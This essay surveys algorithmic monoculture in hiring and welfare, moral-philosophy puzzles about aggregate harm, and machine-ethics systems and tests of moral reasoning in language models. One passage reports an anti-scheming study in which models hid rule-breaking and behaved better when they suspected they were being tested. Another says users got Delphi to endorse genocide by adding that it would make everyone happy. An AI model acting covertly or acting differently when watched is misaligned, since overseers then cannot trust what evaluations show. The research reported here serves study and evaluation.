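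The researchers compared this with an earlier study of 108 large American firms, in which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if firms decided independently. That comparison may make human recruiters look better than they are, because the earlier study used invented applicants. These may well differ less in quality than real ones, which would make rejections look more independent. The pymetrics records also cannot show that the rejections were mistakes, because the study did not test whether the games predict good work. Some people may have been poor candidates for all ten positions. However, in a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each applicant passed at least one of the company's models.

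Having different employers buy from different suppliers may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 language models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them. Some of this may be an artefact of mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. In the paper's simulated job market, 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at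 random.

The same problem affects any plan to have AI systems check one another, because a check is worth much less if the checker makes the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three was GPT-4o, which is old by now, but the findings of Kim and colleagues give no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

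### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

The calculations so far have assumed that the shared model is no more accurate than what it replaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that even a more accurate shared model need not improve decisions overall. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually compare this to planting a single crop, which does well until a new disease arrives, but they show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

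In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked person who is still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Ann is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 4, and Cal is worth nothing. For simplicity, assume that any ranking is either right or exactly backwards. Each firm's own ranking is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's, and a shared algorithm is right 82.5% of the time. If both firms use their own rankings, the combined value of the two people they hire averages 12.32. If both use the algorithm, it averages 12.25. Both firms overlook Ann whenever the algorithm is wrong, so she goes unhired 17.5% of the time, compared with 4% when the firms rank independently.

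Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses it, a firm can expect 6.125 with the algorithm and 6.09 without it, and if the rival doesn't, 6.34 with it and 6.16 without it. So both firms use it and can expect 6.125 each, although they could expect 6.16 each if neither did.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, some more accurate algorithm will trap them in this way if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name in a ranking must on average be better than the next one down. Second, the firm that hires last must be better off if the firm before it chose less accurately. In the proof, they improve the algorithm until a firm whose rival uses it earns the same whether it uses the algorithm too or relies on its own judgement. That firm would earn more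 if its rival also relied on its own judgement, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm, but a slight further improvement makes using it the strictly better choice for each.

The loss in the example is well under 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model of the job market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result shows that replacing each decision-maker with a more accurate one does not always improve the overall outcome. But it gives much less reason to worry about hiring in practice than what happens to people whom every firm rejects.

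### Whether exclusion everywhere is a distinct wrong

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that being rejected everywhere can be a moral problem even if no single rejection wrongs anyone. Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. Her rule is foolish and makes her miss good staff, but she doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race would wrong them, but because of the reason for the rejection, not because the rule was arbitrary.) Now suppose every firm uses software with the shoelace rule hidden in it, so that people without purple laces can't find work. This takes away much of what they could do with their lives, and whoever imposes it on them needs a justification.

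A sensible rule might justify systematic exclusion, though Creel and Hellman think that even a sensible rule may not be enough when the exclusion is severe, and a pointless rule never can. The moral problem is therefore that the exclusion is systematic, and arbitrariness matters because it removes the possible justification. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still reject different people, so their unusual remedy is for employers to pick one at random for each decision. Errors would be just as frequent, but nobody would be rejected every time.

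Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm leaves as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. If a thousand qualified people want 900 jobs, 100 will go without in either case. When a firm's preferred candidates have already found work, it goes further down its list, so the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. On this view, passing a screen is of little use to someone who still doesn't get hired, and the ten-employer example overstates how much independent screening helps applicants.

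Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year, which would be another reason to think it worse. Any decent algorithm, they argue, will respond to new qualifications and recent work. They add that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people will be jobless each year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B jobless. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is jobless again.

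Hedden and Raghavan's reply works where places are scarce and someone else gets the place you lose, but an agency is supposed to pay public benefits to everyone who qualifies. When the system blocked payments to the residents of the burnt hostel, no other claimants got the money. If the housing office, the clinic and the food programme all check identity with the same faulty software, the number of people who get nothing rises from almost none to everyone the software fails. Hedden and Raghavan accept the general point for goods that are not exclusive, such as film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore stronger for welfare than for hiring, one of their main examples.

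Hedden and Raghavan point out an advantage of monoculture that also applies to welfare. If one algorithm determines every outcome, investigators know where to look for discrimination. When many algorithms interact, a group may do badly even though no single algorithm is clearly at fault.

### Harms too small to notice

In all these examples, at least one decision was wrong in itself. It is hard to find such a decision in a case Derek Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a dial a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference from one turn to the next, but by the end he is in agony. Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button once, which turns every victim's dial by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

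Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" plainly act wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do serious harm, even if it has no noticeable effect of its own. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that the case is not really possible as described. If a victim goes from comfort to agony, some press along the way must make a difference that he could report, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it. On this view, we can divide the total harm by the number of presses. A thousand presses cause a thousand people agony, so each press carries an expected harm equal to one person's agony.

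A program that checks each action of an automated system and stops those that would noticeably hurt someone would let every press through. If Kagan is right, the program has to stop treating small harms as zero. But it would also need information about what everyone else is doing, because a press does serious harm only if hundreds of others press too. A program that checks one action at a time doesn't have that information, so it can't calculate the size of each share.

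The same difficulty arises in ordinary administration. Suppose eight offices each take three days longer to process a form. No single delay would trouble anyone much, but a claimant who has to go through all eight in turn waits 24 days longer and misses her rent. Even a perfect record of one office's work would not show this harm.

It also matters whether the small harms fall on the same people. If an agency makes a million claimants fill in a needless five-minute form, it wastes about 83,000 hours, or some 42 working years. But nobody loses more than five minutes, and many philosophers deny that such losses add up to anything like one person's ruined career. Each of Parfit's victims, by contrast, bears a thousand small increases in pain. To find harm of this kind, an investigator has to add up the effects on each person of every system that deals with them. That would require a detailed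 file on everyone, which has dangers of its own.

### Which moral problems a machine can solve in time

A computer can easily keep running totals like these. For some other moral questions, the amount of calculation grows so quickly that no machine could finish it. Stenseke (2023) examines which moral questions are practical to compute in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, using a branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need.

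He begins with a salad bar. If you take every ingredient you like, you look at each one once, so twice as many ingredients means twice the work. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and taste terrible together, so to be certain of the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 different salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

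Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. Choosing ingredients one by one is tractable, but searching through all the combinations is not, because each new ingredient doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as fast could search the combinations of only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

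Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, immediately runs into this problem. A relief agency with 30 possible measures faces the salad problem if the measures affect one another. For example, reopening a road may help only if the clinic at the end of it has power. The agency also has to infer causes from uncertain evidence and plan in a changing world it can only partly observe. Stenseke finds that each of these tasks leads to intractable problems. A machine can score a handful of options quickly, but in general it isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

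Following a short list of specific rules is easier than calculating outcomes. Software can compare a proposed payment with a hundred prohibitions almost instantly. General rules are harder to follow. "Never do anything that will lead to someone's death" requires all the same calculations about outcomes, and a rule based on what would happen if everybody acted the same way requires predictions about how other people would respond. Deriving what a set of rules implies can be even harder. In sufficiently expressive systems of logic, whether a conclusion follows is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs.

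Virtue-based approaches to machine ethics usually have the machine learn good conduct from examples or experience, which moves the difficulty to the training. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a claimant allow more than a million cases, and a learner that could assume nothing about which cases are alike would need an example of every one. Real learners do make such assumptions, and they go wrong when the assumptions are false. Once trained, though, the machine can decide quickly because, as with the airbag, most of the work was done before the emergency.

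Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but his results mostly concern the worst case and the best possible answer. Computers can quickly find approximate solutions to many problems that are too hard to solve exactly. He acknowledges that people face the same limits, and a nurse can still exercise judgement without comparing every possible treatment plan. The results therefore give little support to the idea that machines have no time to judge at all. To handle the hostel fire properly, the benefits system had to understand a short note, which doesn't require searching through billions of possibilities.

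Complexity matters more for harms that show only in the total. An auditor can quickly check whether the system delays payments to one particular group. But an auditor who doesn't know which group to look for could face about 3.5 billion possibilities with just twenty yes-or-no characteristics, including groups defined by only some of them. Somebody has to choose which totals to examine, and the choice affects the result. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the applications for all positions and found no racial disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found such a disparity against Black applicants in about one in ten positions.

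### Degree or kind

Speed and number seem to change harm only in degree. Each of the 750 claimants the machine refused has the same complaint as the eight the clerk refused. But a difference of degree can matter enormously once help runs out. A town with one shelter can take in six families who lose their homes in the same month, but not six hundred. Past that point, each further error does more damage than the one before.

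Sameness can change the kind of harm. A woman whom one office refuses by mistake can usually try another. If every office relies on the same model, she loses that chance, and she has a complaint against whoever let them all depend on it, even if each office had good reason to choose it. Greater accuracy wouldn't fully answer her complaint. A model that wrongly refused one person in a thousand would put fewer people in her position, but those people would still have no other office to try. They need somebody who can review their case without using the model.

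## Trials of machines built to weigh right and wrong

After the hostel fire, the benefits system needed a way to detect from the residents' notes that its rule no longer served its purpose. Researchers have built many machines meant to weigh right and wrong, mostly as small prototypes. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues counted 48, including detailed designs as well as working systems.

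Engineers can build moral judgement into a machine from the top down, by giving it rules or an ethical theory to apply to each case, or from the bottom up, by training it on cases people have already judged. Hybrid methods combine the two.

The choice of method affects when the moral judging happens. In top-down methods, people set the principles at design time and the machine applies them at run time, when someone may be waiting for the result. In bottom-up methods, people judge sample cases beforehand and training extracts a pattern from their verdicts, which leaves little work for run time. A hybrid can do some of the work at each stage.

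### A robot that simulates consequences

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, thought moral machines were impossible until 2014. He recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) that he changed his mind by thinking about a simple good deed. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably intervene. You can do this partly because you can predict what will happen if you don't.

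Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. The engine tries out each move open to the robot, predicts the result for everyone nearby, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Suppose the robot and a woman are both heading for a hole:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
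|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

The robot then chooses its move by a short rule. If the woman is equally safe whatever it does, it takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move least dangerous to her, which here means bumping into her. This is a top-down method, since people wrote the rule and chose the scores, but the machine applies them to a situation nobody had worked through in advance.

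The engine had half a second to compare possible moves before starting again. The simulator ran about 600 times as fast as real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each half-second. Since it looked ten seconds ahead for each move, it could compare about 30 moves in that time.

In the trials, a second robot took the woman's place and the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. The second robot had no information about the hole and drove straight at it, but would swerve to avoid obstacles. The ethical robot saved it in every run by getting in its way.

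The researchers then added a second stand-in for a human, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that over 33 runs the ethical robot saved one stand-in in 16, both in three and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it set off towards one stand-in, turned almost immediately towards the other, and reached neither in time.

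The engine ran twice a second, which was fast enough, but it started afresh each time, and nothing held the robot to the choice it had made half a second earlier. This allowed the robot to waver when there were two to rescue. Starting afresh had made the single rescues reliable, because the simulation was slightly inaccurate and its errors shrank as the robot got closer and ran it again.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two people, but they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide the rule. A reader of the blog post pointed out that Isaac Asimov had already imagined one in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. This rule would be fair to both people, and it would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 failed runs.

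The trials show that a machine can apply a simple moral rule quickly enough to act on it, under very favourable conditions. A tracking system supplied everyone's position, the engineers told the robot where the hole was, and the simulation ran on a nearby laptop. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield describes a later experiment, designed by Dieter Vanderelst, in which an indecisive robot managed to save both. As of 2025, he knew of no ethical robot in use outside research.

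Thirty-three runs are only a sample of what a robot might do. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to establish beforehand what it would do in every possible run. They rebuilt the consequence engine in a simplified world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, and used a model checker, a program that follows every possible course of events. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. But it did prove that whenever the robot registers that someone is in danger and that it has a clear path to them, that person does not fall in.

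This moves part of the checking to design time, when delay does little harm. However, the proof holds only for the grid, where the robot can cross to any square in one step. It also does not cover the hesitation, because whenever both people moved towards the hole at the same time, one of them was out of the robot's reach.

### Proving that a lie is wrong

Winfield's robot evaluates actions by their outcomes, which an engineer can simulate. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* says it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties. But Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, finds Kant's ethics of duty the most natural kind to automate, because it needs little information about the world. The two sources differ because they have different machines in mind. A robot on a small pitch can use physics to calculate outcomes, which isn't possible for a program that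 receives its cases as sentences.

Kant's formula of universal law tells us to act only on principles that we could also will everyone to follow. Singh's program applies it in four steps:

1. A person writes the principle as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. For example: when short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get some easy cash.
2. The program supposes that everyone acts on this principle.
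3. It checks whether the act would still achieve the goal.
4. If not, it classes the act as prohibited.

If everyone made false promises, lenders would stop lending and nobody would get any cash this way, so the false promise is prohibited.

The third step follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant. On a rival interpretation, an act is wrong if it would become impossible once everyone did it. That test rules out false promises, but it doesn't rule out a mother killing her crying children so that she can sleep, because killing would remain possible however many people did it. On Korsgaard's interpretation, the killing is wrong because the mother's principle would defeat her own purpose if all mothers acted on it. She needs to be alive to sleep, and her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

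Singh wrote these ideas in a formal logic of obligation and added them to Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs. Isabelle can list the facts each proof used, so a critic can see what a verdict depends on. To show that lying is wrong, Singh supplied a definition of a lie and one assumption, that if everybody states the same falsehood, nobody will believe it. A lie works only if somebody believes it, so lying fails the test. A joke can also be false, but it can succeed without being believed, so the program permits it.

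The program also deals with a famous objection to Kant. A murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is, and Kant seems to forbid you to lie. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is hiding his purpose, so you are lying to a liar, which is permissible. Singh's program reaches the same verdict, but the proof is less impressive than it sounds because it doesn't use the common-sense assumptions about belief. According to a note beside the proof, those assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition.

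Singh compared the program with the bare logic and with an earlier formal version of Kant, using eight tests of faithfulness to the philosophical literature, such as whether obligations never contradict each other. The program passed all eight, the earlier version passed two, and the bare logic passed none. Since Singh wrote the tests and checked the program against them while developing it, the results are stronger evidence that it does what Singh intended than that it would judge new cases well.

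The main difficulty with new cases is the first step, which a person does by hand. As Singh acknowledges, a liar called John Doe could pass the test by writing his own name into the circumstances, because hardly anyone else would act on such a principle. To prevent this, somebody has to know that a name is morally irrelevant. The hostel fire raises a similar problem. If the agency's principle is to block repeated payments to one account in order to prevent fraud, it seems to pass, since blocking would still prevent fraud if every agency did it. If the goal is instead to pay each claimant exactly once, blocking the residents defeats it. The verdict depends on which goal goes into the program, and choosing that goal requires the judgement that the system lacked.

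Once someone has stated a principle in the right form, a computer can usually find a short proof in seconds, although no program can settle every question in a logic this expressive. Singh says the system is not ready for deployment, because it would need another program to turn real situations into principles. This was still an open problem in 2022.

### Learning from human verdicts

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, avoids the translation problem by working in ordinary English. A user describes an action and Delphi returns a short verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi, which had no hand-written rule about bears, labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

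The researchers collected 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations, mostly from paid workers recruited online. Many of the situations came from forums where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, and from a newspaper advice column. The collection contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, because the researchers also turned statements into questions, combined actions with different circumstances and reversed statements to create opposites. They then trained a language model on the collection for about three days. The model learned to classify actions as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to add a phrase such as "it's rude".

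People had finished making their moral judgements before anyone asked Delphi a question. Delphi then turned a description into a short answer with little delay, because it didn't simulate consequences or search for a proof. Singh points out that it also gave no reasons that a critic could check.

The best-known result is Delphi's 92.8% accuracy on examples it had not seen, where an answer counted as accurate if people recruited online found it plausible. When Delphi had to choose between good, bad and discretionary, it matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 40.6%.

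Jiang and colleagues compared the 92.8% with a score of 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time, and concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 was given no examples in that test, and its score rose to 82.8% when the researchers put 30 sample judgments in its instructions. Most of the gap therefore closed without retraining, and much of GPT-3's initial shortfall may have come from a lack of information about what the questioners wanted.

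The public soon found worse failures than the test had suggested. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Users easily got it to make racist and sexist statements, and even to endorse genocide. Singh reports that one way to do this was to add that genocide would make everyone happy. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

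The system could score above 90% and still fail in these ways because the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. Visitors to the website asked about whatever they liked, and many were trying to make the system fail. An automated claims system is in a similar position when it receives unusual or dishonest claims.

The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question. The researchers released an improved version, and the public eventually sent more than four million queries. Other groups used Delphi as a component, for example to steer game-playing agents towards socially acceptable behaviour. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared more than three years after the website.

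Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi only describes what people tend to think and does not tell anyone what to do. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) disputes this, arguing that a system which answers "it's wrong" to any situation is issuing moral prescriptions, whatever its makers intend. The distinction is especially hard to maintain if other software acts on the answer. If a benefits system stops a payment because Delphi labels it wrong, Delphi's answer has determined what happens to the claimant.

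Jiang and colleagues argue for a mixed method in the long run. They compare their approach to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for general patterns in many people's considered judgments. Rawls later added that ethics has to "work from both ends", using principles to correct common prejudices and judgments about cases to correct bad principles. A machine that learns only from cases also learns the prejudices of the people who judged them. Delphi's makers had already tried to reduce this by including examples of offensive stereotypes labelled as bad.

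### Training on a written set of values

Companies now give language models their values by a mixed method of this kind. Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company writes a set of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a further stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

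People still make the basic moral choices, but they set them out in a text that may run to a few dozen pages instead of judging a million cases one by one. The model then applies the text to the sample cases. This saves a great deal of human labour, but if the model misreads a principle, the error can enter its own training.

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It mostly explains reasons and relies on good judgement instead of laying down rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic also asks the model to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical commitments, because training may have gone wrong and a model with bad values could be as confident as one with good values. Anthropic says it uses the document to generate training examples and rank answers, and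 acknowledges that the model may not always live up to it.

OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. The 2025 versions set out, among other things, whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, a business customer and a user give conflicting ones. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a way to train models on such texts. A model first receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies before it answers. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results. Engineers keep the good examples, remove the policy from the requests and train the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown it. Further training rewards answers that comply with the policy.

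With this method, some of the judging happens again at run time, when the model works through how the policy applies to the request. This can take from a few seconds to several minutes. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were better at refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and refused fewer harmless ones.

Outsiders can confirm only part of what the companies claim. Anyone can read the documents and compare them with how a model behaves, but the training data and most of the process are private. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, trained models to reason about a short set of principles against deception, then gave them tasks designed to elicit covert acts, such as hiding that they had broken a rule. The rate of covert acts by o3, an OpenAI model of that year, fell from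 13% to 0.4%.

That is a large improvement, but some serious failures remained. The models sometimes reasoned that they were probably being tested, and they misbehaved less when they reasoned this way, so the true effect of the training may be smaller than measured. The result supports the claim that training on a text changes how models behave in tests, but it does not establish whether they understand the principles. Other researchers have examined that question by testing models' moral reasoning directly.

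Unlike Winfield's robot or Singh's program, a language model of this kind could read the notes on the hostel residents' files, and it might have noticed that the double-payment rule was never meant for them. That would help the residents only if the agency also let the model depart from the rule or send the case to someone who could.

### Whether moral dilemmas make good tests

Testers often give moral machines dilemmas, in which every option is bad. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. His main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about a self-driving car that is bound to kill someone. Players chose who should die, for instance a passenger or several pedestrians. They had made nearly 40 million such choices by the time the study appeared in 2018. They generally preferred to save humans over animals,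 more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

The game's makers presented it as a study of what people prefer, but three of them soon joined a proposal to automate such decisions by combining people's answers, as if in a vote. LaCroix says that if a tester then scores a car by how closely it follows the majority, the score measures agreement with public opinion. It would be a mistake to call it a measure of ethics, because most people might be wrong.

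LaCroix also objects that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one, in a 1967 paper on abortion. She wanted to find out which differences between cases make us judge them differently. Philosophers learn from a dilemma when people's intuitions change between versions, even if no one has the correct answer. LaCroix fears that companies will treat a high score as proof that their products are ethical.

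LaCroix accepts that if there are no moral facts, as a sceptic might argue, public opinion is the best standard we could have. He considers this irrelevant to his criticism because researchers usually present their results as measuring more than opinion. They could address the criticism by labelling their scores as measures of opinion. Other researchers he cites, including Bjørgen and colleagues (2018), defend certain kinds of dilemma as benchmarks.

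Winfield's trials suggest a stronger reply. We can know that a robot should save one of two people in equal danger, if it can, without knowing which one. Saving neither was the worst result available, and the balanced dilemma exposed a defect that 33 single rescues would never have revealed. Tolmeijer and colleagues, discussing machines that do nothing when people disagree, point out that not acting is also a moral choice. So a dilemma can be a good test if the tester checks for clearly bad answers and does not pretend that one of the others is correct.

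LaCroix's complaint that there is no right answer has less force against Delphi. One of Delphi's sources, a set of moral scenarios for testing language models, deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and most of the rest concerned everyday conduct. LaCroix's other complaint still applies, because Delphi's score measures agreement with the people who judged the examples. If those people share a prejudice, a machine that reproduces it will score better than one that doesn't.

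The hostel fire isn't a dilemma either, because paying the residents harms nobody. A tester could pair it with forty claims on a fraudster's account. A system that always paid or always refused would then get one of the two cases wrong.

### How much time a machine needs to judge

None of these machines failed because it had too little time to decide. Winfield's robot compared 30 moves in half a second, while the other robots on the pitch needed ten seconds to travel 70 centimetres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so a similar decision system might help it plan for a child near the kerb but not for one already in front of the bumper. An airbag has even less time, so its designers make the moral judgements in advance.

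Office work allows far more time for reasoning. If a language model spent 20 seconds reasoning about each of a million benefit claims, one copy would need about 231 days, but 200 copies could finish in just over a day. The extra reasoning would raise the agency's computing costs, but claimants would hardly notice a delay.

An AI agent working on a single task can't always divide the work in this way, because each step may depend on the result of the one before. Twenty seconds of reasoning before each of 1,000 steps would add over five and a half hours. Its owner may want it to reason only before the steps that matter, such as logging in to somebody else's computer. That requires a quick way to recognise those steps, which could miss one that looks routine.

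The prototypes also relied on work that takes time outside a laboratory. A tracking system located everyone for Winfield's robot, Singh wrote out the principles by hand, and Delphi's users decided which facts to mention. Someone who types "killing a bear to save a child", for example, has already picked out the two facts that matter. Current language models can do more of this work themselves by reading files, messages and records. The agency could give one all forty notes and get an answer within a minute, but only if the charity had already sent them.

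## Tests of moral reasoning and moral conduct in language models

Suppose a language model reads the charity's forty notes and correctly recommends paying the hostel residents. The agency still can't tell from this answer whether the model would do as well after a flood, or with notes in broken English, because it may have responded merely to the word "fire" and not to the residents' hardship.

According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, Haas and colleagues (2026) argue in Nature that most tests measure only moral performance, meaning whether a model gives acceptable answers. The group, made up of academics and Google DeepMind researchers, wants tests of moral competence, which would also check whether the model gives those answers for the right reasons. Many people already prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's ethics columnist.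 Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, objects that calling such reasoning "moral expertise" presumes a capacity that nobody has a test for.

The distinction matters in practice, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. A tester might score five thousand cases, while the benefits system decides a million. A high score predicts how well the system will handle the other cases only if whatever produced the right answers in the test also works outside it. Competence would be a reason to expect that, so Haas and colleagues consider it the best evidence of reliable performance on a large scale.

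Moral competence is hard to test for because language models can imitate it. Their training text includes most published moral puzzles and commentary on them, so a good answer to the trolley problem may be mostly recall. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model would answer badly if it guessed what the questioner wanted to hear. One of their questions involves a case of artificial insemination that would make a father his child's half-brother.

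Moral questions also depend on many considerations at once. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not when you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. To find out whether a model responds to the right details, a tester has to vary them one at a time. In the hostel case, changing the fire to a flood should not change the verdict, but replacing the charity with a stranger none of the residents has heard of should.

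Finally, cultures disagree about morality, so testers have no single set of correct answers. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to write evaluations for different cultures. The disagreement matters less in some cases, since it is hard to think of a moral tradition that would let thirty-nine people go hungry because they shared a bank account.

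### Whether models reason well about moral cases

Many tests give the model a scenario with the moral features already picked out and score only its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised both practices and added that testers rarely checked whether a model notices when it needs more information. They scored five abilities separately: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising gaps in the information.

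A caseworker with the hostel files would need all five. She has to notice the fire and ignore the design of the charity's letterhead. She has to decide how much the risk of fraud should count, explain why, and reach a decision that fits her explanation. She should also realise that she doesn't yet know whether the residents agreed to the arrangement.

Under favourable conditions, the models' reasoning was rated as good as people's or better, but they had trouble finding the relevant features among irrelevant ones. This is a serious weakness for office work, because real files contain mostly irrelevant detail, and the relevant parts aren't marked.

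*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, a philosopher listed the points that a good analysis should cover and weighted them by importance. The models wrote free-form analyses, and another language model judged which points each analysis covered. Even the leading models covered only about 60 to 75% of the checklists.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays. (Seth Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues, so this is not simply a quarrel between two camps.) An essay that follows one line of argument will leave out some considerations its author knows about. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the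 philosophers' checklists they covered:

| Model | Covered by its checklist | Covered by its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are small enough to run on a good laptop, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing checklists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the moral knowledge they need. The checklist test may instead be too easy. A long list of standard concerns, such as who might get hurt, what people have promised and whether there is an alternative, would match many of a philosopher's points in almost any dilemma. The essays separate strong models from weak ones far better.

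Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only the model or only the philosopher had raised. They chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most considerations of their own, which should have favoured them. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 considerations raised only by the model and 2,542 raised only by the philosopher, a ratio of 2.3. GPT-5.4 was one of the judges and also the model with the best result, but leaving out its own checklists lowers the ratio only to 2.1. Zhu and Lazar accept that moral reasoning is not a matter of naming as many considerations as possible.

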